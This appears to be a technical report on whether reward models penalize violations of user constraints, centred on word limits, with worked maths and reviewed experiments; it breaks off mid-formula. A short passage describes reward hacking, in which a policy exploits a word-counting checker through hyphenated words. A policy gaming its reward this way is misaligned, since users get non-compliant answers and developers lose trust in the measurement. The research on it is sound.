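# Can Reward Models Reliably Penalize Violations of Fine-Grained User Constraints?

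## Reward models, constraints and ways of checking them

A reward model is a language model trained to score text. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, which estimates how the people whose preferences went into the training data would judge the response. Developers use that number to choose among responses or to train another language model, called the policy, to write them. Training the policy this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Users often attach exact conditions, called constraints, to a request, such as a length limit, a format or a word to avoid. A response can be good in every general respect and still break a constraint.

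Suppose a baking supplier runs a help assistant whose system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before every conversation, requires it to answer in French. A user asks why bread dough has to rest, and wants at most 80 words, three bullet points and no use of the word "very". The policy writes two answers. The long answer is fluent and informative, in French, with three bullets, but runs to 130 words. The short answer is plainer and a little flat, but it has 62 words and meets all four constraints.

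The user may well prefer the long answer if the limit of 80 was a rough guess, but that answer is useless if the text has to fit on a printed label.

### From preference pairs to a score

A reward model learns from comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern with OpenAI's InstructGPT. The team first fine-tuned a language model on example answers written by contractors. Contractors then ranked between four and nine outputs for each prompt, and the team trained a reward model to predict which output contractors would prefer. A ranking of K outputs contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each prompt yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons. Finally, the team trained the language model to earn high scores from the reward model.

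Other projects show an annotator two responses and ask how strongly they prefer one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes five-point and eight-point scales; an even number of points rules out a tie. Most teams then discard the strength of the preference and keep only the prompt, a "chosen" response and a "rejected" one. Because these labels are relative, if both answers about bread dough ran past 80 words, one would still be labeled "chosen".

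Developers can also make pairs without an annotator. Lambert gives the example of a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which each sentence starts with the letter g. The developer prompts a model once with the condition and once without it, then stores the first poem as chosen and the second as rejected, both under the prompt that includes the condition. Both poems need to be checked, since the one written without the condition may happen to satisfy it, and the one written with it may fail.

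To turn a language model into a reward model, developers usually add a small linear layer that reads the model's internal state at the last token (the last word or word piece of the text) and outputs one number. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The standard link between scores and preferences is the Bradley-Terry model, which takes its name from Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. It sets the probability that an annotator prefers response y₁ to response y₂ equal to the sigmoid of the score difference:

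$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, each has a predicted probability of 0.5 of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's probability to 0.73, and a lead of three points raises it to 0.95. Adding ten to every score changes no prediction, because the predictions depend only on the difference between scores. A score of 4.2 therefore has no meaning by itself, and it does not mean that a response met some share of its constraints.

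Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the annotator's actual choice, with y_c for the chosen response and y_r for the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Suppose an untrained reward model scores a long answer 2.0 and a short answer 1.0, but the annotator chose the short one because of the word limit. The model gives that choice a probability of 0.27, so the loss is 1.31. Training then raises the short answer's score relative to the long one's. When the short answer scores 2.0 and the long one 1.0, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. The loss has no term for word count or language. These affect the score only through annotators' choices, so the reward model can miss a constraint. If the annotator had overlooked the word limit and chosen the long answer, training would have pushed the two scores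 in the opposite directions.

### Four kinds of scorer

The model just described is a scalar reward model. It computes its number in one pass over the text, without generating intermediate steps. From here on, "reward model" without an adjective means this kind.

A generative reward model is also trained to judge, but it writes an analysis before giving a verdict. *OmniVerifier-C1* (2026) distinguishes generative reward models, which produce explicit rationales, from traditional ones, which only assign scores. For the bread answers, the analysis could list the four constraints and check them one at a time, but the count it gives for the long answer may still be wrong.

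A language-model judge is a general language model prompted to score responses. Lambert treats judges and generative reward models under a single heading, and the border between them is loose; this report distinguishes them by whether the model was specially trained as a scorer. He reproduces a well-known judge prompt from MT-Bench, a test of chat models. The judge is told to choose the assistant that better follows the user's instructions and answers the question, considering factors such as helpfulness, accuracy, depth and level of detail, and to give a short explanation followed by a verdict of A, B or tie. It is also told not to let the length of the responses influence its evaluation. This rule is meant to stop judges from favouring long answers, but a judge that took it literally would not penalize the 130 words. A judge can also assess one response at a time, giving it a mark from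 1 to 10 or answering a narrow question such as whether the response is in French.

A program checker is ordinary code. *Instructions are all you need* (2025), a paper on training models to follow instructions, describes it as a function that takes a response and a constraint and returns 1 if the response satisfies the constraint and 0 otherwise. The long answer gets 0 for length and 1 for each of the other three constraints. The short answer gets 1 for all four. Three bullets that each contained only a French greeting would also get 1 for all four, because the code doesn't check whether the response explains anything about dough.

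### Hard and soft constraints

In *VerIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) call a constraint hard if simple rules or code can verify it, as with length, and soft if checking it requires understanding meaning, as with style. *IFDECORATOR* (2025) gives "exactly 100 words" and a JSON format as examples of hard constraints, and a specified emotional tone as a soft one. A common approach, also used in *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025), is to check hard constraints with code and soft ones with a language-model judge.

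All four constraints on the bread answer are hard. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a test of 541 prompts built from 25 types of instruction that a simple deterministic program can verify. These types include a maximum number of words, an exact number of bullet points, forbidden words and the language of the whole response. The line between hard and soft constraints depends on how much code a team is willing to write. Peng and colleagues count only length, format and keywords as hard and use a language model to check everything else, so they would class the rule about French as soft.

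Even a hard constraint has borderline cases. A policy replying in French can easily obey a ban on the English word "very". A string search would accept *très*, but a person might decide that the user meant to exclude it too. Zhou and colleagues describe an instruction to end an email with a fixed sentence, where the model produces the sentence but wraps it in the asterisks that mark bold type. A plain string match counts this as a failure, so they define a second, looser check, which accepts a response if it passes after removing bold and italic marks, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these. The looser check can make the opposite error, and would accept an 85-word answer under an 80-word limit if the opening line had seven words, because removing that line leaves 78.

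Evaluations can measure constraint satisfaction as the share of constraints met or as the share of prompts on which the response meets every constraint. The long answer scores three out of four on the first measure and counts as a failure on the second. IFEval reports both, while *Replay Failures as Successes* treats an instruction as followed only if the response meets all its constraints.

### How a reward selects or trains a policy

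The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N. The policy generates N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the system returns the response with the highest score. Suppose a user asks for an answer about bread dough in under 80 words, and five of the policy's sixteen responses meet that limit. The system returns a compliant answer only if one of those five gets the highest score. If none of the sixteen meets the limit, the returned answer will break it however the reward model scores them. Best-of-N leaves the policy unchanged, but in a variant called rejection sampling, developers then fine-tune the policy on the highest-scoring responses.

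Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, changes the policy's weights. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a further model, the value function, estimates the reward that was to be expected. The gap between the two is the advantage. When it is positive the algorithm makes the tokens of that response more likely, and when it is negative, less likely. PPO limits the size of each step by clipping: once an update has raised the probability of a well-rewarded token by more than a set fraction, that token gives no further push. Training also carries a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The full objective, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it, is

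$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

Here π is the policy, π_ref is a frozen copy of the model before this stage, and the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from that copy's. β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps the clipping but drops the value function. The policy generates a group of responses to the same prompt, and the advantage of each is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. For example, a program might check four answers about bread dough, giving 1 to an answer that meets all four constraints and 0 to any other. If one answer passes, its advantage is +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58, so the update moves the policy towards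 the passing answer. If all four fail, every reward equals the average and the group provides no signal from the reward. Both PPO and GRPO can use rewards from any source, including a reward model, a judge or code.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves. Rafailov and colleagues start from the objective above and show that its best policy multiplies each response's probability under π_ref by exp(r(x, y)/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Turned around, this expresses the reward through the policy: r(x, y) equals β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only score differences between responses to the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is the reward model's loss with the policy's own log-probabilities in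 place of the scores:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

Training widens the gap between the chosen and rejected responses, giving the most weight to pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. In the basic method, the policy generates no new text during training for a scorer to score. What it learns about the 80-word limit therefore depends directly on what the pairs record or omit.

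### What it would take to penalize violations reliably

At a minimum, a reward model should score a response that obeys a constraint above one that breaks it but is otherwise equal. If the responses differ in other ways, the scores are hard to interpret. A higher score for the long bread answer could mean that the limit had no effect on the score, or that it lowered the score by less than the better prose raised it. It is also unclear in advance whether a poor response that satisfies a constraint is better than a good one that misses it. To address this problem in its set of precise instructions, *REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, takes all the responses to a given prompt from the same model, to hold quality roughly level. It also leaves out constraints that visibly damage the writing, such as one requiring each word to start with the next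 letter of the alphabet. For the bread request, a fairer test would compare the long answer with a careful cut of it to 78 words. Some users need more than this minimum. For the printed label, any answer that fits has to outscore any answer that does not, however well written, and a penalty of fixed size may be too small for that.

The ordering should also hold across types of constraint. A reward model that gave higher scores to shorter texts, whatever the request, would pass every test with an upper length limit but fail when a user asked for at least 400 words. A model might also handle bullet points well but forbidden words badly, or apply the user's constraints but not the developer's rule about French. An average over types can hide such gaps, so the evidence has to cover length, format, wording, language and soft constraints such as tone, in both system prompts and user messages.

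Finally, the penalty has to keep working while a policy is trained against it. A test set contains responses collected beforehand, whereas a policy in training keeps producing new ones and shifts towards whatever scores well. Rafailov and colleagues give this as a reason for the KL penalty, which keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. Outside that range, the policy can raise its reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure, which is called reward hacking. A policy can exploit program checkers too. For example, code that counts words by splitting at spaces counts a string of ten hyphenated words as one. Malik and colleagues call benchmark accuracy necessary but not sufficient for good RLHF training. The most important test for the bread assistant is whether the trained policy keeps its answers under 80 words when a new user asks about something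 else.

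## What theory predicts about preference training and constraints

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt. This limits which preference pairs can teach a reward model anything about a constraint. To see how, split the score into two parts:

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + c\,o(x,y)$$

The term q(x, y) is the quality of the response apart from the constraint, and o(x, y) is 1 if the response obeys the constraint and 0 otherwise, so c is the penalty for a violation. A real reward model has no separate parameter for c, but writing the reward this way lets us work out what preference data can determine.

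### Which pairs carry information about a constraint

For a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r, the score difference is

$$q(x,y_c)-q(x,y_r)+c\,\big[o(x,y_c)-o(x,y_r)\big]$$

If both responses obey the constraint, or both violate it, the bracket is zero and changing c has no effect on the loss. Suppose two answers about bread dough run to 110 and 130 words when the limit is 80, and the annotator picks the clearer one. That choice carries no information about the limit. An annotator might mind 130 words more than 110, in which case the pair would carry a little information, but the printed label is the same for both answers.

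Pairs in which both answers violate the constraint can even do harm. If the more detailed answer is usually preferred when both are too long, training raises the score for detail, which tends to favor longer answers.

The number of pairs in which exactly one response obeys a constraint, and which are therefore informative about it, depends on how often the policy obeys. If each response obeys independently with probability p, the chance that a pair is informative is 2p(1−p). This is 42% at p = 30%, but only 9.5% at p = 95% and about 4% at p = 2%, so a constraint that the policy nearly always obeys or nearly always violates yields few useful comparisons.

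The reward model also has to generalize from those few comparisons to prompts that nobody has compared. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast reward modeling with public leaderboards that rank chatbots by the same formula. One leaderboard had 1.7 million comparisons for 130 chatbots, or more than 26,000 for each on average. In reward modeling, each response typically appears in a single comparison, so N responses come with only N/2 comparisons. That is far too few to estimate every response's score separately, so the reward model has to infer scores from features that responses share. Some features, such as length and bullet points, depend only on the response, but to judge whether a response stays within its prompt's limit, the model has to relate the two texts, which it must learn to do from other prompts with other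 limits.

### What an inattentive annotator teaches

Suppose an annotator notices one violation in five. On noticing it, the annotator picks the obeying response; otherwise, the annotator picks at random between two answers of equal quality. The obeying response then wins 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60% of the time. A reward model that fits these choices sets σ(c) = 0.6, which gives

$$c = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41$$

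The reward model correctly penalizes the violation, but it adds that penalty to the rest of the score, so other qualities can outweigh it. Suppose the long answer's extra detail is worth 1.0, meaning that a detailed answer beats a plain one 73% of the time when no constraint is at stake. The long answer then gains 1.0 for detail and loses 0.41 for breaking the limit, so the reward model still ranks it first, by about 0.59.

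If the annotator notices a share n of violations, the same steps give a penalty of c = ln((1+n)/(1−n)). The annotator has to notice about 46% of violations for the penalty to cancel a detail bonus of 1.0.

Adding the two effects is an approximation. Sun and colleagues show that the Bradley-Terry model follows if each annotator compares the responses' true values plus a personal bias for each response, and the difference between the two biases has the same logistic distribution for every pair. An annotator who either spots a broken rule or misses it completely does not fit that description. On pairs where the violating response has the extra detail, this annotator would pick it 0.8 × 0.73 = 58% of the time, so it would still lead, but by about 0.34 rather than 0.59.

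The arithmetic would also be the same if annotators noticed the extra words and did not mind them. Only missing the words is a mistake, but a preference label does not record whether an annotator missed them or accepted them.

### How often people miss requirements

The one-in-five figure is invented, and the available studies give only indirect evidence about the real one. The closest is *InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that breaks each instruction into yes-or-no questions, such as whether every review in the answer is one sentence long. The study treated the majority verdict of three experts as the truth for five language models' answers to each of 50 instructions. Majority votes of three Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, all with approval ratings above 90%, matched the experts' verdicts on 84% of the questions, and on 81% in the harder half of the set.

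These workers answered a question about each requirement. Annotators who only have to say which answer is better don't get this prompting, so they might miss more violations. But the 84% figure doesn't show how many violations the workers missed, because it combines missed violations with false alarms. On the whole benchmark, with GPT-4 as the judge, six later models met between 78% and 89% of the requirements. On answers like theirs, a worker who ticked "yes" every time would score about as well as these crowdworkers while catching no violations.

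Qin and colleagues also had the experts rate each answer as a whole from 1 to 5, before going through the separate questions. The researchers compared how consistently the experts ranked pairs of models under each method. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.28 for the overall ratings and 0.53 for the separate questions. Ordinary preference data resembles the overall ratings because both use a single judgment to cover everything.

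Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, studied what influences such judgments. One group of crowdworkers marked 900 outputs for ten kinds of error, including failure to meet the prompt's formatting or length requirements, and another group gave overall scores from 1 to 5. A regression then estimated how much each error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most, while factual errors and misstatements of the request lowered it much less.

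In a further experiment, they instructed models to write more or less assertively, then compared the errors crowdworkers marked with careful annotations of their own. Crowdworkers underreported factual errors and misstatements of the request, especially when the text sounded confident. Assertiveness had no significant effect on how often crowdworkers reported formatting errors. This is some evidence that the result doesn't extend to word limits and bullet points, which an annotator can check without knowing the subject. Crowdworkers seem to miss the most errors where checking takes effort, so soft constraints may be more vulnerable than hard ones.

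Effort and expertise probably explain much of the spread in results. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), which used long inputs, only 24% of crowdworkers passed an attention check designed to be simple and visible, even though the researchers had screened participants, run several pilots and offered a bonus for passing. *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (2024) instead used 14 faculty members and graduate students, who trained on practice cases and spent about six minutes on each real one. On a sample of 210 cases, annotators of this kind reached an average F1 score (which combines missed errors and false alarms) of 95.7 out of 100. People can detect errors reliably if a project pays for the time, so the notice rate in a preference dataset depends heavily on how its makers collected the data.

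### From a score gap to a trained policy

A ranking mistake matters more once a policy trains on it. Rafailov and colleagues' result, described above, gives the best policy under the KL-penalized objective: it multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. Let g be the score of an obeying response minus that of a violating one, and assume for now that g is the same for every such pair of responses to the prompt. Adding up the probabilities of all obeying responses and all violating ones then gives

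$$\frac{P(\text{obey})}{P(\text{violate})} = \frac{P_{\text{ref}}(\text{obey})}{P_{\text{ref}}(\text{violate})}\; e^{\,g/\beta}$$

Suppose a policy keeps its answers under 80 words 30% of the time, so its odds of obeying the limit are 0.43, and β is 0.5. If obeying and violating answers are equally good apart from the limit, g is +0.41, the odds rise by a factor of 2.25, and the policy obeys about 49% of the time. If violating answers contain the extra detail, g is −0.59, the odds fall to less than a third of their starting value, and the policy obeys about 12% of the time.

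The table repeats the calculation for more attentive annotators.

| Violations noticed | Obeying answer wins, at equal quality | Penalty c | Obedience after training, equal quality | Obedience after training, violator's detail worth 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 0.41 | 49% | 12% |
| 50% | 75% | 1.10 | 79% | 34% |
| 80% | 90% | 2.20 | 97% | 82% |

Under strong optimization, the sign of the gap matters more than its size. Lowering β magnifies the gap's effect, whether the gap is positive or negative. At β = 0.1, a gap of +0.41 would raise obedience from 30% to 96%, while a gap of −0.59 would lower it to about 0.1%. Best-of-N selection behaves similarly. With four responses and a constant positive gap, the reward model picks a response that obeys whenever there is one, which happens 76% of the time. With a constant negative gap, it does so only if all four obey, which happens less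 than 1% of the time.

The constant gap is the weakest assumption here. Without it, the factor exp(g/β) becomes the average of exp(r/β) over obeying responses divided by the same average over violating responses, both taken under the starting policy. The exponential gives most of the weight to the highest scores. Suppose obeying responses all score 0.41, while half of the violating responses score +1 and the other half −1. Violating responses then score lower on average, yet training at β = 0.5 reduces obedience from 30% to about 20% because the policy shifts towards the violating responses that score +1. An average penalty measured on a fixed set of responses can therefore wrongly predict whether training will increase or reduce obedience.

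These figures describe the optimum of the training objective. Training may stop well short of it, or may lead the policy to produce responses that the reward model no longer scores accurately.

### How much reward models use the prompt

In the cases so far, the reward model at least detects whether the response obeys the constraint. To do this, it must use the constraint in the prompt, which the loss does not guarantee. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* that different prompts in a dataset usually come with different response pairs. A model can therefore reduce its loss by learning which responses look better, without using the prompts.

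They tested QRM-Llama3-8B, a publicly available reward model, on two datasets used in its training. For each pair of responses, they replaced the original prompt with others drawn at random from the dataset. The gaps between the two responses' scores stayed centered around their original values. It is reasonable for some of the gap to remain, since a well-written answer stays well written under an unrelated prompt. But a gap that stayed the same when a constraint changed would be a clear failure, because replacing "at most 80 words" with "at least 100 words" should reverse which of the two bread answers scores higher.

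Mao and colleagues then split each score gap into a prompt-free part and a prompt-related part. The prompt-free part is the amount that must be subtracted to make the two responses evenly matched on average over the prompts that could plausibly have produced them. They find it by binary search. For example, if the long bread answer leads by 1.0 under half of those prompts and trails by 1.0 under the other half, the prompt-free gap is zero. If it leads by 0.59 under all of them, the whole gap is prompt-free.

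One of their experiments comes close to a test of constraints. They trained a one-billion-parameter reward model on SHP, a public preference dataset, and then on a version with extra pairs. To make the extra pairs, they copied half of the original pairs, swapped the labels, and added a length instruction to the prompt. If the original winner was the longer response, the instruction was to be as short as possible; otherwise, it was to be as long as possible. A model that used the prompt could learn both sets of preferences without conflict. Instead, the prompt-free part of the reward came to dominate and favored the responses that had originally lost. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a general test of reward models and the predecessor of REWARDBENCH 2, fell from 52.0% to 46.4%. When they prioritized pairs with a small prompt-free gap, accuracy recovered to 51.6%. RewardBench does not measure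 whether the model follows the added instructions, so the drop shows that the two sets of labels interfered with each other, not that the model failed to follow length instructions. The model was also small, and its accuracy was low to begin with.

Evidence from mathematics is more mixed. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) used reward models to pick the best of several solutions, with and without the question in their input. These models were trained on labels of correct and incorrect solutions, not on preference pairs. When one model chose among 16 solutions, average accuracy on four sets of problems was 66.5% with the question and 66.1% without it, compared with 64.4% with no selection. In another setup, choosing among eight solutions raised accuracy from 24.8% to 35.2%, and removing the question reduced that to 32.2%. Pairing solutions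 with the wrong questions eliminated the gain, leaving accuracy at 24.0%.

Those reward models clearly responded to the question when it contradicted the solution. They often did not need the question, perhaps because a worked solution repeats most of the problem's numbers. But a 130-word answer about dough does not show that there was an 80-word limit, so a reward model that reconstructs the task from the response would miss the limit.

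A remedy proposed by Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* has the same difficulty. They train a decoder to recover a numerical representation of the prompt from the response, and use the decoder's error as an extra signal in reward training. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.22% to 86.83%. But the signal favors responses that stay on topic, so it gives little reason to prefer one bread answer over the other, since both are on topic. Their theory also treats features such as verbosity as independent of the prompt, but this is false when the prompt sets a word limit.

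In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) penalize the reward model when its internal state contains information about a chosen attribute, such as which of two responses is longer. This is meant to stop the model from favoring long answers regardless of quality. If the penalty removed all information about length, no score computed from that state could enforce a word limit. In practice, a weight balances the penalty against the preference loss, so some of that information may remain.

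Asking the scorer to write out its reasons does not solve the problem either, because it can choose the right response for a bad reason. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared critiques written by generative scorers with critiques written by people. When the scorer chose the right response, its critique was still flawed 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44% of the time for a seven-billion-parameter generative reward model. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged how well each critique, including its own, matched the human one, and it may have counted some critiques as flawed that gave sound reasons the human critic had not mentioned. Training that rewards only the final choice would still reinforce flawed critiques that accompany a correct choice.

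### What better pairs could change

The Bradley-Terry loss does not prevent a reward model from learning constraints. Sun and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the error in the preference probabilities predicted by a neural network trained with this loss approaches zero as the number of comparisons grows. The true reward must be a function of a known numerical representation of the prompt and response, and preferences must vary smoothly with that representation. A strict 80-word limit makes the reward change abruptly between the 80th and 81st word, and the representation may not record the word count that precisely. The network also converges to the preferences of the people who supplied the labels. If annotators notice one violation in five, more data of the same kind would make the estimate of the 0.41 penalty more precise but would not make the penalty larger.

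Different data would produce a larger penalty. A developer can cut the long bread answer to 78 words with little loss of content and have a program pick the winner, so that the response that follows the constraint wins every time. If 99% of the labels favor that response, the fitted penalty is 4.6, far more than the detail bonus in the example. Lambert's goldfish poems, written with and without the condition, are broadly similar pairs, although they may differ in more than whether they follow it.

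Developers can also reuse the same two responses with opposite labels, once under "at most 80 words" and once under "at least 100 words", so that the model needs the prompt to predict which response is preferred. A model that ignores the prompt must give the pair the same score gap both times. Its average loss is lowest when that gap is zero, and even then it is ln 2, or about 0.69, which is no better than guessing. Only a model that uses the limit can do better. Mao and colleagues added pairs based on much the same idea, and ordinary training still handled them badly, so including the necessary information in the data does not ensure that a model will learn from it.

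Theory does not determine the notice rate for each type of constraint, how much detail adds to the reward model's score, or how well a network that learned to count words up to 80 would handle a limit of 300. It also does not determine how widely scores vary among the violating responses a policy produces during training. Depending on these quantities, the same loss can raise the bread assistant's obedience from 30% to 97% or lower it to 12%, and only measurements on actual reward models can narrow that range.

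## Experiments on length limits

Word limits conflict with reward models' tendency to score longer responses higher, which is one of their best-documented biases. In the bread example, the long answer gains points for its detail and often more for its length alone. The penalty for exceeding 80 words has to outweigh the two combined.

### The preference for longer answers

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured this bias in reward models built on a seven-billion-parameter Llama model. They sampled eight answers to each prompt and correlated the scores with the answers' lengths. On WebGPT, a dataset of human preferences between long-form answers, the average correlation was 0.72, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. The annotators preferred the longer answer in only 55.7% of their comparisons, so training had amplified a slight bias in the labels.

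Policies trained with PPO exploited the reward model's preference for longer answers. On WebGPT questions, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens, and only 2% of the gain in reward remained when the researchers compared answers of similar length. They also replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only by how close they came to a target length. The resulting policy beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons simulated with language models, against 58% for the policy trained with the real reward model.

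Early remedies tried to separate length from quality. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, trained a large scorer together with a small one. They gave the small scorer deliberately noisy input so that it would learn little besides length, and discarded it after training. In one setting, a policy trained with the remaining scorer wrote answers about 15% shorter than a policy trained with an ordinary reward model. Singhal and colleagues instead balanced the training data so that longer answers were preferred as often as shorter ones. On WebGPT this cut the correlation with length to −0.13, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, which is close to chance.

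*One Bias After Another* (2026) found that state-of-the-art reward models trained to have no length bias can overcorrect and penalize long answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) attributes such overcorrection to how developers balance length in their training data. It also reports that overcorrection makes reward models less likely to prefer a correct but wordy math solution over a wrong but concise one.

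### Why a neutral reward model can still ignore a limit

Debiasing removes the average effect of length across prompts, whereas a length limit applies to a single prompt. The short bread answer is right under "at most 80 words" and wrong under "at least 100 words", so a reward model that enforced both limits could show no correlation between score and length over the two requests. A reward model that ignored length would also show none. If every prompt in a dataset had an upper limit, a model that enforced the limits would have a negative correlation, which a debiasing method would try to remove as a bias.

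*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) introduces FiMi-RM, one of the more precise methods for reducing length bias. A small network learns to predict the reward model's score from the response's token count alone. The reward model then trains on the usual preference loss plus a term that penalizes correlation between its scores and the small network's predictions. Training alternates between the two models every eight steps. The fitted curve rose steeply up to about 100 tokens and then flattened, whereas earlier methods had assumed a linear relation between length and score.

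With Qwen2.5-7B as the base model, accuracy rose from 56.9% to 65.7% on pairs where people had preferred the shorter response and fell from 80.7% to 73.6% where they had preferred the longer one. Overall accuracy hardly changed. When the reward model relabeled preference pairs for DPO, the trained policy averaged 174 tokens per answer, compared with 254 under the ordinary reward model. The method reduces verbosity, but its small network doesn't take the prompt as input, so it fits one curve for every request. Zhao and colleagues note that users sometimes ask for longer answers.

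Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, let the influence of length vary with the prompt. Their reward model has one output for quality, q, and another for length, ℓ. A third output reads only the prompt and sets the weight w that length receives:

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + w(x)\,\ell(x,y)$$

On WebGPT this model ranked 63.2% of pairs correctly, compared with 62.2% for an ordinary reward model and 59.1% for one trained on balanced data. Uniform debiasing therefore seems to lose accuracy partly because it suppresses people's real preferences for length.

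This form is closer to what a limit requires, because the weight could become negative when a prompt demands brevity. But training pushes ℓ to rise with the number of tokens. If ℓ were the length, a negative weight would give a ten-word answer a bonus over a 78-word one, although both are within an 80-word limit. For an upper limit, the reward should drop sharply once an answer exceeds the threshold, but length should not affect it before then. Bu and colleagues' main experiments use ordinary questions, so they do not show whether the model could learn such a threshold.

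### Reversing labels when an answer breaks the limit

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), from Meta and New York University, takes a more direct approach by putting limits into the training prompts. It starts with 3,200 preference pairs from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations written and ranked by people. It drops 223 pairs whose responses differ by fewer than ten words and makes two new versions of each remaining pair. Each new prompt begins with an instruction to answer "using N words or less".

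Suppose the annotator preferred the 130-word bread answer to the 62-word one. In one version, the word limit N is the longer answer's length plus ten, or 140. Both answers meet that limit, so the long one still wins. In the other version, the program draws N at random between 62 and 130. If it draws 80, the long answer breaks the limit and the label flips to the short one. If the annotator had preferred the short answer, it would win in both versions.

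Pairs with a longer winner thus appear with opposite labels under different limits, as in the design described above. The paper reports 1,083 reversed labels, but its rule reverses one label for each pair with a longer winner, and it reports 1,894 such pairs. With 1,894 reversals, the shorter response wins about 68% of the new comparisons, so a model could reduce its loss somewhat just by favoring the shorter response whenever a limit appears.

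The team trained policies with DPO on the original and new pairs together and compared them with policies trained on the original pairs alone. For the test, they added a length limit to each of 802 prompts from AlpacaEval, a general test of chat models. Each limit was the length of the shortest answer that any of three strong models had given to the unmodified prompt. A program counted the words in the policies' answers.

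| Starting model | Over the limit after ordinary DPO | Over the limit after DPO with added limits |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, base | 65.8% | 7.1% |
| Llama 2 70B, chat | 15.1% | 2.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 58.1% | 6.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 7.1% | 3.1% |

The experiment also shows that obeying a limit is different from being brief. The researchers trained another policy from the Llama 2 base model with a version of DPO that penalizes long responses. At the stronger penalty setting, this policy averaged 178 words, compared with 216 for ordinary DPO, but it still broke 45.0% of the limits. When the researchers cut every limit to a tenth of its length, the ordinary DPO policy exceeded almost all of them, and the length-penalized policy showed a similar trend. The policy trained with limits exceeded fewer than 10%, although limits that short were rare in its training data. When the prompt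 had no limit, it averaged 220 words, slightly more than the 211 of ordinary DPO, so it had not learned to be brief in general.

The effect on response quality is less clear. In the test with limits, the win rate of the Llama 2 base model's policy rose from 4.6% to 13.6%, but any answer over the limit lost automatically, so better compliance may account for much of this gain. On the standard test without limits, its win rate rose from 8.6% to 9.9%, while the Llama 3 instruct policy's fell from 25.8% to 22.7%.

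All the limits were maximum word counts, phrased the same way in training and testing. The experiments did not include minimums, such as "at least 100 words", or other phrasings of a limit. The results show that preference pairs can teach a policy to respect a limit, but because DPO trains the policy directly, they don't show how well a separate reward model would score new responses against one.

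### Comparing prompts for the same response

In *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* (ICLR 2026), Cai, Zhu and colleagues do train a separate reward model on length limits. In their preliminary experiments, models trained with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss learned length instructions quickly but often overfitted to length at the expense of content. This fits the drop in general accuracy that Mao and colleagues saw after adding pairs with length instructions and swapped labels.

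Cai and colleagues add pairs with one response and two prompts to the ordinary comparisons, and train the model to predict which prompt the response fits better. They build these pairs from existing comparisons, each with a prompt x, a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r. For example, x might ask about bread dough without giving a length limit, and the annotator might have chosen a 130-word answer over a 62-word one.

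For the chosen answer, they add a length instruction that it breaks, such as "at most 80 words". Call the new prompt x⁻. The 130-word answer fits x better than x⁻, so its score under x should be higher. For the rejected answer, they add a length instruction that it meets, which could be the same limit, and call that prompt x⁺. The 62-word answer should score higher under x⁺ than under x. The two probabilities have the Bradley-Terry form:

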